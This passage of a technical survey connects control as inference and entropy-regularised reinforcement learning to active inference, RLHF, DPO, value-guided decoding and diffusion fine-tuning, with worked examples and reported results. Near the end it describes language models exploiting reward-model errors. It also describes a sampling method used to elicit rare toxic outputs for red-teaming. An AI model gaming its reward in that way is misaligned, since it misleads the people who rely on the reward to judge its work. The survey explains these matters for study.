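Much of the earlier work never addressed unknown environments. Todorov, Kappen and Toussaint used inference to plan in systems whose dynamics they knew. The 2020 criticism does not contradict Levine's account of maximum entropy reinforcement learning as exact or variational inference. In soft Q-learning and SAC, entropy is a heuristic for exploration. It can keep an agent from settling too early on one solution, but it does not direct the agent towards what it does not know.

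O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that these algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, work easily with neural networks, and reveal connections between methods. They object to the claim that the algorithms also offer a natural exploration strategy, and to terms such as "optimality" and "posteriors", which suggest that the method has already dealt with the agent's uncertainty. This criticism is right, but nearly all methods that explore by random actions also fail on DeepSea, whether or not they were derived from inference.

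### Active inference and a reward for information

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, also describes action as inference but explicitly rewards the agent for gaining information. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, derive both approaches in the same notation and trace the difference to where each encodes the agent's goals.

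The inference view of control adds an optimality variable and leaves the model of the world alone. Active inference instead builds the goals into the model as a prior over observations, p̃(o), which makes rewarding observations probable in advance. For a plan, the quantity to minimise is the expected free energy,

-E[log p̃(o)] - E[ KL( q(s | o), q(s) ) ]

where q(s) is the belief about the hidden state before an observation and q(s | o) the belief after it. The first term favours rewarding observations. The second is the expected information gain, and it favours actions after which the agent's beliefs will change a lot. Millidge and colleagues show that if active inference puts the goals in the likelihood instead of the prior, the information term disappears. In fully observed problems the result is then the same as control as inference. The price of the information term is a biased model,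 in which the agent predicts that it will get what it wants.

We can treat the environment as the hidden state for one choice in the problem with an unknown action. Trying that action shows which of two equally likely environments the agent is in, so the information gain is log 2, or 0.69. With ten actions and λ = 1, this gain doubles the action's weight and raises its probability from 4% to 8%. The gain would be the same if the unknown reward were ±0.002, or if no rounds remained to use the answer, because it measures only how much the agent learns. The ideal agent values that knowledge by how much it will improve its later rewards.

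*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) makes this difference precise. If the reward function is fixed, an exploration bonus based on information gain increases regret, and even a carefully calibrated one has no better guarantee than a bonus based on visit counts. The information-gain bonus is worthwhile when someone chooses the agent's goals after seeing its data. In that case, a method that tracks uncertainty only about the values for each fixed goal can have regret of order K/ln K over K episodes, so it hardly improves. Information gain avoids this, but so does an older kind of confidence set.

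### Putting the unknown into the model

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep the optimality variable and add what it lacked. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, introduce a second binary variable that represents uncertainty. Its probability P_U is high where the agent has little data, and the reward for planning becomes

(1 - P_U) × estimated reward + P_U × uncertainty

An agent thus largely ignores early reward estimates, which are unreliable, instead of adding a bonus to them. Ma and Lee prove a regret bound that matches the best possible one over long runs, up to logarithmic factors. On a noisy five-state chain, their method earned 3,473 in 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling also scaled worse on DeepSea, possibly because it kept resampling when it had nearly finished learning. They also prove that a strong but wrong prior can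 make their agent choose the worse of two actions indefinitely.

Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, models the unknown reward as a hidden state that drifts over time and that the agent observes with noise. Conditioning on success in all future rounds then produces an exploration bonus, so none has to be added by hand. Drift and noise both increase uncertainty, but drift raises the value of exploring because there is always something new to discover, while noise lowers it because each observation reveals less. Common methods explore more in both cases. In simulations, Piray's formula matched or beat Thompson sampling and several other standard methods. Its derivation relies on approximations and addresses choosing among options whose rewards change on their own, not planning through a sequence of states.

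O'Donoghue and colleagues left open how to extend their ideas to large, complex problems. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) trains networks to estimate values together with their uncertainty. It identifies problems with representing and propagating that uncertainty, and introduces an algorithm, DEVOTE, that outperformed strong exploration methods on difficult benchmarks. Large-scale directed exploration is therefore possible, though it requires a considerably more complex method than adding an entropy bonus.

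### Mathematics or the meaning of a word

The two sides apply Bayes' rule to different unknowns and do not dispute each other's theorems. In the original construction, the model is given and the unknown is which trajectory the agent would follow if it succeeded. For the critics, the unknown is which environment the agent is in, and therefore which policy is best. Calling both answers "the posterior over optimal actions" hides this difference, and an agent that uses the first in place of the second can take exponentially longer to learn.

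The word "inference" was ambiguous even for known environments. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, find that "planning as inference" has referred to several different calculations, such as finding the most probable trajectory or averaging over all of them. Each weights the entropy terms of a variational problem differently. Planning has its own weights, and the earlier types of inference are adequate substitutes only when the environment involves little randomness.

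Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, proposes treating the whole policy as the unknown and making each policy's probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while another gives no reward and returns to the same state 90% of the time. At λ = 1, Tolpin's rule gives the unrewarded action a probability of 0.27. An entropy bonus raises this to 0.78, because the agent collects another bonus each time it returns. Here too the randomness has a different meaning, since it represents uncertainty about preferences in an environment that the agent can already simulate.

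Researchers in active inference have a similar disagreement. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, prove that adding suitable "epistemic priors" to the model turns planning with an information term into ordinary variational inference. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends these priors to unknown parameters of the environment and adds a correction that cancels the reward for random actions. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) objects that a desire for information is not prior knowledge about the world. It instead treats information gain as a constraint on the solution, and this constraint has no effect once the agent's plan provides enough information.

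## Language models and diffusion models as soft control problems, 2019 to 2026

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action a is the next token. The next state is always s with a appended, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) already describes language models as policies whose states are prefixes and whose actions are symbols. Only the choice of tokens is random, so the conditioning recursion and the fixed-dynamics recursion agree.

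The reference policy ρ is the pretrained model, trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of texts. The reward r usually comes only at the end, for example 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 otherwise.

### Tilting a pretrained model

Let y be a complete answer to a given prompt. By the tilting result, the model with the largest expected reward minus λ times its divergence from ρ is

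p*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

To write a text from p* one token at a time, we need the desirability of each prefix, which is an average over the pretrained model's own completions of it:

z(s) = E_ρ[ exp(r/λ) | s ]

Under p*, the texts that begin with s have a combined probability of ρ(s) z(s)/Z. Dividing this quantity for the longer prefix sa by the same quantity for s gives the next-token rule,

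π(a | s) = ρ(a | s) · z(sa)/z(s)

Suppose the pretrained model completes "The film was" with two words. The first is "very" with probability 0.6 or "not" with probability 0.4. After "very" comes "good" with probability 0.2, and after "not" comes "bad" with probability 0.7. Praise earns a reward of 1, and λ = 0.5, so each favourable text has a weight of e², or 7.39. Then

z("very") = 0.2·7.39 + 0.8 = 2.28

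z("not") = 0.7·7.39 + 0.3 = 5.47

and the desirability at the start is 0.6·2.28 + 0.4·5.47 = 3.56. The tuned probability of "not" is 0.4·5.47/3.56 = 0.62. Over complete texts the result is:

| Text | Reward | Pretrained probability | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| very bad | 0 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| not bad | 1 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| not good | 0 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The tuned model starts with "not" more often because the pretrained model tends to follow it with "bad". When the reward is 0 or 1, z(s) depends on the pretrained model only through p(s), the probability that the pretrained model's completion of s succeeds, and z(s) = 1 + p(s)(e^(1/λ) - 1).

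### Human feedback as evidence

The best-known use of this target is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in the form Ziegler and colleagues gave it in 2019. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Further training raises the language model's expected reward minus λ times its divergence from the pretrained model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty explains why the recipe works. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward. In tasks from translation to code generation, models trained for reward alone became less fluent and more repetitive. A perfect reward would not prevent this collapse, because even if one text really is the best, nobody wants a model that can write nothing else. (For translation or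 summarising, they concede, one might want only the best output, but a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is.)

With the penalty, the pretrained model acts as the prior, exp(r/λ) as the likelihood, and p* is the posterior. Training minimises KL(π, p*), which makes it an I-projection, or variational inference. Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view in separating the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. The same target can also be approximated without training, for example by generating texts and discarding the unacceptable ones. A bad result can then come from a badly chosen target or a poor approximation.

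They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for tuning language models. Their evidence is a method that instead minimises KL(p*, π), the M-projection, and gets comparable results even though this is not equivalent to maximising a reward. For text, the disagreement is mostly about terminology, because the dynamics are deterministic and both projections lead to p* if the network can represent it.

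Korbak and colleagues also mention a regularity that had no explanation yet in the Bayesian view. During training, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the pretrained model. If rewards under the pretrained model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, tilting produces exactly this relation. The average reward rises by s²/λ and the divergence is s²/(2λ²), so the gain is s√(2·KL). A partly trained model need not lie on this curve, so this is at most part of the explanation.

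### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, runs the formula for p* backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(y) = λ log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) + λ log Z

The usual model of human comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, says that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^-d), where d = r(y₁) - r(y₂). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels:

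d = λ log( π(y₁)/ρ(y₁) ) - λ log( π(y₂)/ρ(y₂) )

DPO adjusts π to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, without a separate reward model or new samples from the language model. In the film example, λ times the log-ratio is 0.37 for "not bad" and -0.63 for "very bad". Their difference, 1, equals the true difference in reward.

This derivation treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) repeat it token by token in *From r to Q*. When the reward comes only at the end, the soft recursion gives

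λ log( π(a | s)/ρ(a | s) ) = V(s) - V(sa)

with V = -λ log z as before, and V = -r for a finished text. The values cancel along the text, so the training objective is the same as before. Each token's log-ratio now has a meaning of its own, since it measures how far the token lowers the soft cost-to-go. For "not bad", the first word contributes 0.22 and the second 0.15.

A language model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before normalising them, are then a soft Q-function with the sign reversed. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is optimal for some reward. This is a weak claim on its own, since a suitable reward can explain any behaviour, but the reward becomes informative when it is fitted to preference data.

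They tested the token-level reading with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. In one example, they changed a correct summary of a job offer so that it gave the wrong salary and position. The log-ratios changed at the wrong words and stayed similar elsewhere, although the training data contained only rankings of whole summaries. This is encouraging but rests on a few examples.

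Rafailov and colleagues ran a second test with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. If the log-ratios already include future reward, searching for the most probable text under the tuned model should work like searching for high reward. On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial texts instead of one raised the win rate against the human-preferred summary by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, probably because a stronger search also finds more of the errors in the learned reward.

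The theory also explains why DPO often makes the preferred answers in its own training data less probable. The average of log(π/ρ) over texts drawn from ρ is -KL(ρ, π), which is never positive. Practitioners commonly train the model on the preferred answers first and use the result as ρ, so those answers resemble samples from ρ. Their average log-probability therefore has to fall as π moves away from ρ. Rafailov and colleagues saw this decline in their experiment, but no clear trend when they skipped the initial training on preferred answers.

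### Lookahead in next-token prediction

An energy-based model assigns each complete text y a score R(y) and a probability exp(R(y))/Z. The tuned model p* has this form, with R = r/λ + log ρ. The score takes the whole text into account, but computing Z requires a sum over every possible text. A next-token model is easy to sample from but seems to account for only one step ahead.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the two kinds of model correspond one to one. Let the score of a text be a sum of token rewards r(s, a). Define

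q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ_b exp( q(sa, b) )

with q = r for the token that ends the text. A next-token model with logits q then gives every text the same probability as the energy-based model. This is the soft Bellman equation at λ = 1 with an entropy bonus, and Blondel and colleagues derive it from nothing more than the chain rule of probability. Computing q from r requires a backward pass over all possible continuations. Recovering r from q is much easier, because one only subtracts the log-sum at the next position, and this can happen at all positions in parallel.

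Tuning with a KL penalty then amounts to distilling an energy-based model into a next-token model, and Blondel and colleagues bound the error of this distillation. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in general the same way, with the negative Q-function as the energy of an action.

The correspondence assumes that q can be any function of the prefix. Under this assumption, predicting one token at a time does not rule out planning, because the logit of the first token can reflect everything that may follow. The correspondence does not show whether a network learns such logits.

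### Guiding a fixed model with learned values

One can also leave the pretrained model alone and multiply its next-token probabilities by learned desirabilities. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Q♯*. Because z(s) is a plain average over completions by the pretrained model, they can learn it from finished texts with known rewards. Soft Q-learning instead trains a network towards targets that depend on its own changing predictions, which is often unstable. Their procedure repeats these steps:

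1. The currently guided model writes the beginning of an answer, up to a random point.
2. The unguided pretrained model finishes the answer, which then receives its reward.
3. A value network learns to predict the distribution of final rewards from each prefix after that point.

The first step matters because guidance leads to prefixes that the pretrained model would rarely generate. The network predicts the distribution of rewards rather than z, so the same network works for every λ.

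The main baseline is controlled decoding, which tilts by the exponential of the average reward instead of averaging the exponentials. Zhou and colleagues show the difference with a small tree. The left branch always earns 0.1. In the right branch the pretrained model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is only 0.05. If both branches are equally likely at first and λ = 0.1, controlled decoding goes left 62% of the time, and as λ falls it goes left almost always. The soft value of the right branch is

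λ log(0.05·e^10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.70

so the optimal policy goes left only 0.2% of the time. This optimism is correct here. The 5% describes the model's own choice of words, and once in the right branch the guided model can make the good choice deliberately, for a penalty of λ log 20, or 0.30.

In the main experiment, a value network with 1 billion parameters guided models with 8 billion on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (primary school) and a 500-problem sample of MATH (school competitions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the divergence from the pretrained model in brackets:

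| Problems and pretrained model | Unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

Q♯ is more accurate than controlled decoding in every row, but by at most 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. The difference in divergence is much clearer, since Q♯'s is only a third to a half as large. The same small network also raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

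Another test of Q♯ shows that ordinary next-token training can fail to produce lookahead. The model is given a graph in which several paths leave a central node, and must write out the path to a given goal. Models trained on this task pick the first step at random and then follow that path to its end, so with five paths they succeed a fifth of the time. Tuning with a policy gradient method did not fix this, and DPO reduced the accuracy to zero. Q♯ solved the task almost perfectly, but so did controlled decoding. The result therefore supports learning values of some kind, but not soft values in particular.

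### Correcting the guidance with weighted samples

Learned desirabilities are never exact, and guidance by inexact ones produces the wrong distribution. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their method extends K partial texts at once. It draws each next token from some proposal q and gives the longer text the weight

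w = ( ρ(a | s)/q(a | s) ) · ( ψ(sa)/ψ(s) )

where ψ, the "twist", is the learned estimate of z. The method then redraws the K texts in proportion to their weights, which copies the promising ones and drops others. At the last token, the true exp(r/λ) replaces ψ(sa). The resulting estimate of Z is therefore unbiased however poor ψ is, and the samples approach p* as K grows. With ψ = z and the optimal policy as the proposal, every weight after the first prefix is 1, and a single text is enough.

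Zhao and colleagues used this to search for rare bad behaviour. A small story-writing model had to produce stories that a classifier judged toxic with more than 99% confidence. Plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Drawing tokens with the learned twists gave nearly exact samples from the target distribution with orders of magnitude fewer attempts. Redrawing then made little difference because the twists had already guided the choice of tokens.

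They also compared ways of learning. Their contrastive method raises ψ on prefixes of texts from the target and lowers it on prefixes from the current guided model. Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error in the recursion for ψ. Two further methods retrain the language model itself: PPO, which minimises KL(q, p*), and distributional policy gradient, which minimises KL(p*, q). One task was to write a one-star review beginning "I bought this". The other was to write 15 tokens that lead into 10 given ones. The table gives the divergences from the target, without any redrawing:

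| Method | Review, KL(q, p*) | Review, KL(p*, q) | Infilling, KL(q, p*) | Infilling, KL(p*, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.4 | 15.0 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

The infilling task supplies exact samples for training, because the model can write 25 tokens and the last 10 can then be treated as given. Distributional policy gradient uses these samples directly, which probably explains why it did best on this task. Soft Q-learning did worse than the contrastive method throughout. The recursion defines the right values, but reducing its error at each step was not the best way to learn them in these small models.

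### Trajectory balance in generative flow networks

Zhao and colleagues mention another way of learning, path consistency, which Guo and colleagues had applied to text in 2021 and Hu and colleagues in 2023. The work of Hu and colleagues comes from research on generative flow networks (GFlowNets). A GFlowNet builds an object x step by step and aims to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a positive score R(x). A common training objective, trajectory balance, requires along every construction path that

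Z · Π_t π(a_t | s_t) = R(x) · Π_t P_B(s_t | s_{t+1})

The backward policy P_B gives a probability to each possible last step. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, with Z as a learned number.

A text has only one possible last step, which is adding its last token, so P_B = 1. With R(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/λ), taking logarithms and multiplying by -λ gives

-λ log Z = -r(y) + λ Σ_t log( π(a_t | s_t)/ρ(a_t | s_t) )

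which is path consistency over a whole trajectory, with -λ log Z as the soft value of the prompt.

The backward policy P_B matters when an object can be built in several ways. Suppose two molecules have the same score, but one can be assembled in two orders and the other in only one. Control with an entropy bonus makes all three orders equally likely, so it produces the first molecule twice as often as the second. P_B prevents this by dividing each molecule's score among its assembly orders. In the control problem, this adds a cost of -λ log P_B at each step.

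### Denoising as control

A diffusion model starts from pure noise X₀ and removes it in small steps until an image X₁ remains. The state is the current noisy image and the time, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The pretrained denoiser is the reference policy. The reward comes at the end, for instance from a model of human preferences between images.

In continuous time this is path integral control. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) write the tuned process in *Adjoint Matching* as

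dX = ( b(X, t) + σ(t) u ) dt + σ(t) dB

where b is the pretrained drift, u the added control, σ the noise level and dB standard Gaussian noise with variance dt. The control cost ½|u|² per unit of time is the divergence from the pretrained process. With λ = 1, the soft value is V(x, t) = -log E[exp(r(X₁)) | X_t = x], averaged over the pretrained process.

One would expect the tuned model to produce images from the pretrained distribution tilted by exp(r). It does not in general, because the control can only change what happens after the initial noise. The tilting holds separately for each X₀, and the joint distribution of start and end is

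p*(X₀, X₁) = p(X₀, X₁) exp( r(X₁) + V(X₀, 0) )

The extra factor exp(V(X₀, 0)) cancels the advantage of favourable noise. This is harmless for language models, since the start is a prompt someone has chosen. It matters for diffusion models because the initial noise is only a means of producing the image.

Suppose there are two equally likely noise patterns. The pretrained model produces a good image 90% of the time from the first and 10% of the time from the second. Good images have a reward of 1 and others 0. Half of all images are good, so e/(1 + e), or 73%, of images in the tilted distribution should be good. Tuning raises the rates for the two patterns to 96% and 23%, so only 60% of images are good overall. If the noise completely determined the image, tuning would change nothing, leaving the rate at 50%.

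### The memoryless noise schedule

The bias disappears if X₀ and X₁ are independent, because V(X₀, 0) is then the same for every starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by choosing σ(t). A pretrained model allows many samplers with the same distribution of noisy images at each time. Some add no fresh noise along the way, while others add a lot and compensate with a stronger pull towards probable images. If a noisy image at time t is β_t times noise plus α_t times a clean image, the required schedule is

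σ(t)² = 2η_t, with η_t = β_t ( β_t α̇_t/α_t - β̇_t )

where a dot means the rate of change. For the common choice α_t = t and β_t = 1 - t, this gives σ² = 2(1 - t)/t, which is infinite at the start. The fresh noise therefore erases every trace of X₀. With this schedule, denoising is the exact time reversal of a process that gradually adds noise until nothing of the image is left. An early random sampler for diffusion models, DDPM, already had this property. Flow matching models, which usually turn noise into images without adding any fresh noise, did not, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues were the first to tune them in this way.

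Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' training method, adjoint matching, relies on the best control being u = -σ ∇V. For each simulated path, it works backward from the finished image to find how a small shift at an earlier time would have changed the reward, then trains u by least squares to match the result. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that the exact calculation would include derivatives of the control network. Adjoint matching omits them, which saves computation and keeps the same optimal control. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues report that its images are more realistic and fit their prompts better than those of earlier methods, including when judged by preference models not used in training, and that the images have good diversity. The 2026 paper extends the training objective to other noise schedules, for which the memoryless guarantee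 no longer applies.

### Designing molecules in 2026

In a recent application, Zhu and colleagues use the soft recursion to analyse CoMole, a system that designs molecules. The reward depends on whether the finished molecule is chemically valid and how closely it matches the requested property, and PPO approximates the optimal policy.

CoMole's main change is to the size of an action. The divergence of a denoising step is the sum of the divergences of the decisions in it, so if the divergence per step is limited, each decision can change less when there are more of them. Building a 55-atom molecule from single atoms requires 1,540 decisions per step, one for each atom and each pair of atoms. CoMole builds with larger pieces, such as rings. If the same molecule is made of 10 pieces, each step requires 145 decisions, including how the pieces attach to each other.

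Zhu and colleagues tested CoMole on nine properties, generating 10,000 molecules per setting, and it matched the requested value best on all nine. Its average error was more than 44% lower than the best competing method's on two sets of polymer properties, and 13% lower on a property of small molecules. More than 94% of its molecules were valid without repair. When the same system worked with single atoms instead of larger pieces, validity fell from 95% to 7%. This supports the choice of larger pieces, although such a large drop probably has causes besides the divergence allowance, since one wrong bond can invalidate a whole molecule.

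CoMole draws the number of pieces before denoising starts and never changes it, so tuning cannot raise the probability of sizes that better suit the target. The initial noise poses a similar problem.

### Errors in values and rewards

The exact recursion cannot be computed for text. With 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 texts of length 100, and once two texts diverge, they never return to a shared state. All the methods therefore have to estimate values, and the estimate is hardest where guidance would help most. Suppose the pretrained model solves a problem one time in a thousand, and λ = 0.1. Then z = 1 + 0.001(e^10 - 1), or about 23, nearly all of it from the rare success. A hundred sampled answers will contain no success 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 1, the same as for an impossible problem. *Q-SFT* (2024), which applies ordinary Q-learning to tasks such as dialogue, points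 out that learning values differs so much from predicting tokens that it usually requires extra output layers with fresh weights.

Errors in the reward are more dangerous because tilting magnifies them. Overrating a text by ε multiplies its weight by exp(ε/λ). For example, suppose the pretrained model writes a worthless text once in a million times, and the reward model gives that text 1 and everything else 0. The tuned model then writes it with a probability of about three in a million at λ = 1, 2% at λ = 0.1, and 99.8% at λ = 0.05.

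Reward models do make such errors. Korbak and colleagues note that language models can learn to exploit them, and that even the people who supply the comparisons agree only about 70% of the time. The KL penalty limits the damage, but it doesn't depend on whether the reward is real or false. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but did not raise the true reward. Stopping training early at a given divergence worked about as well.

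### Agents that act on the outside world

Language models increasingly act as agents that run programs, call other services and use websites, which makes the dynamics random again. If the 5% chance of earning 1 in Zhou and colleagues' tree depends on whether an outside server responds, the agent cannot make it respond, so the right branch is worth only 0.05, less than the sure 0.1 on the left. Averaging exponentials over complete trajectories would still value the right branch at 0.70, which is the optimism of the conditioning recursion. Controlled decoding's ordinary average would be correct. An agent that both writes text and waits for outside responses needs the soft average for its own tokens and the ordinary average for the responses.

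*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the tilted distribution over whole trajectories as a target for agents whose model weights are inaccessible. Its proof that this distribution is the optimal policy assumes the agent can choose any distribution over trajectories, which is false if trajectories include random responses from outside the agent.

The websites that agents use can also change, and *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests the effect with 355 tasks on three kinds of website system. Agents first learn reusable procedures. The researchers then rearrange the site, alter the page code that the agents rely on, or add pop-ups that block their clicks, while keeping the task the same. Success rates fell and the agents needed more steps, with pop-ups causing the most trouble.

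Chen and colleagues analyse the problem using a soft policy proportional to ρ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where ρ represents the learned procedures. They estimate rewards and transition probabilities from recent episodes only and add a bonus for uncertainty. Over K episodes, the total loss compared with a policy that always knows the current dynamics grows at most as K^(2/3)(D + 1)^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where D measures the total change in the environment. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero only if D grows more slowly than K. The proof covers a finite set of states and does not extend to their practical method for real web pages, which follows the same principle.
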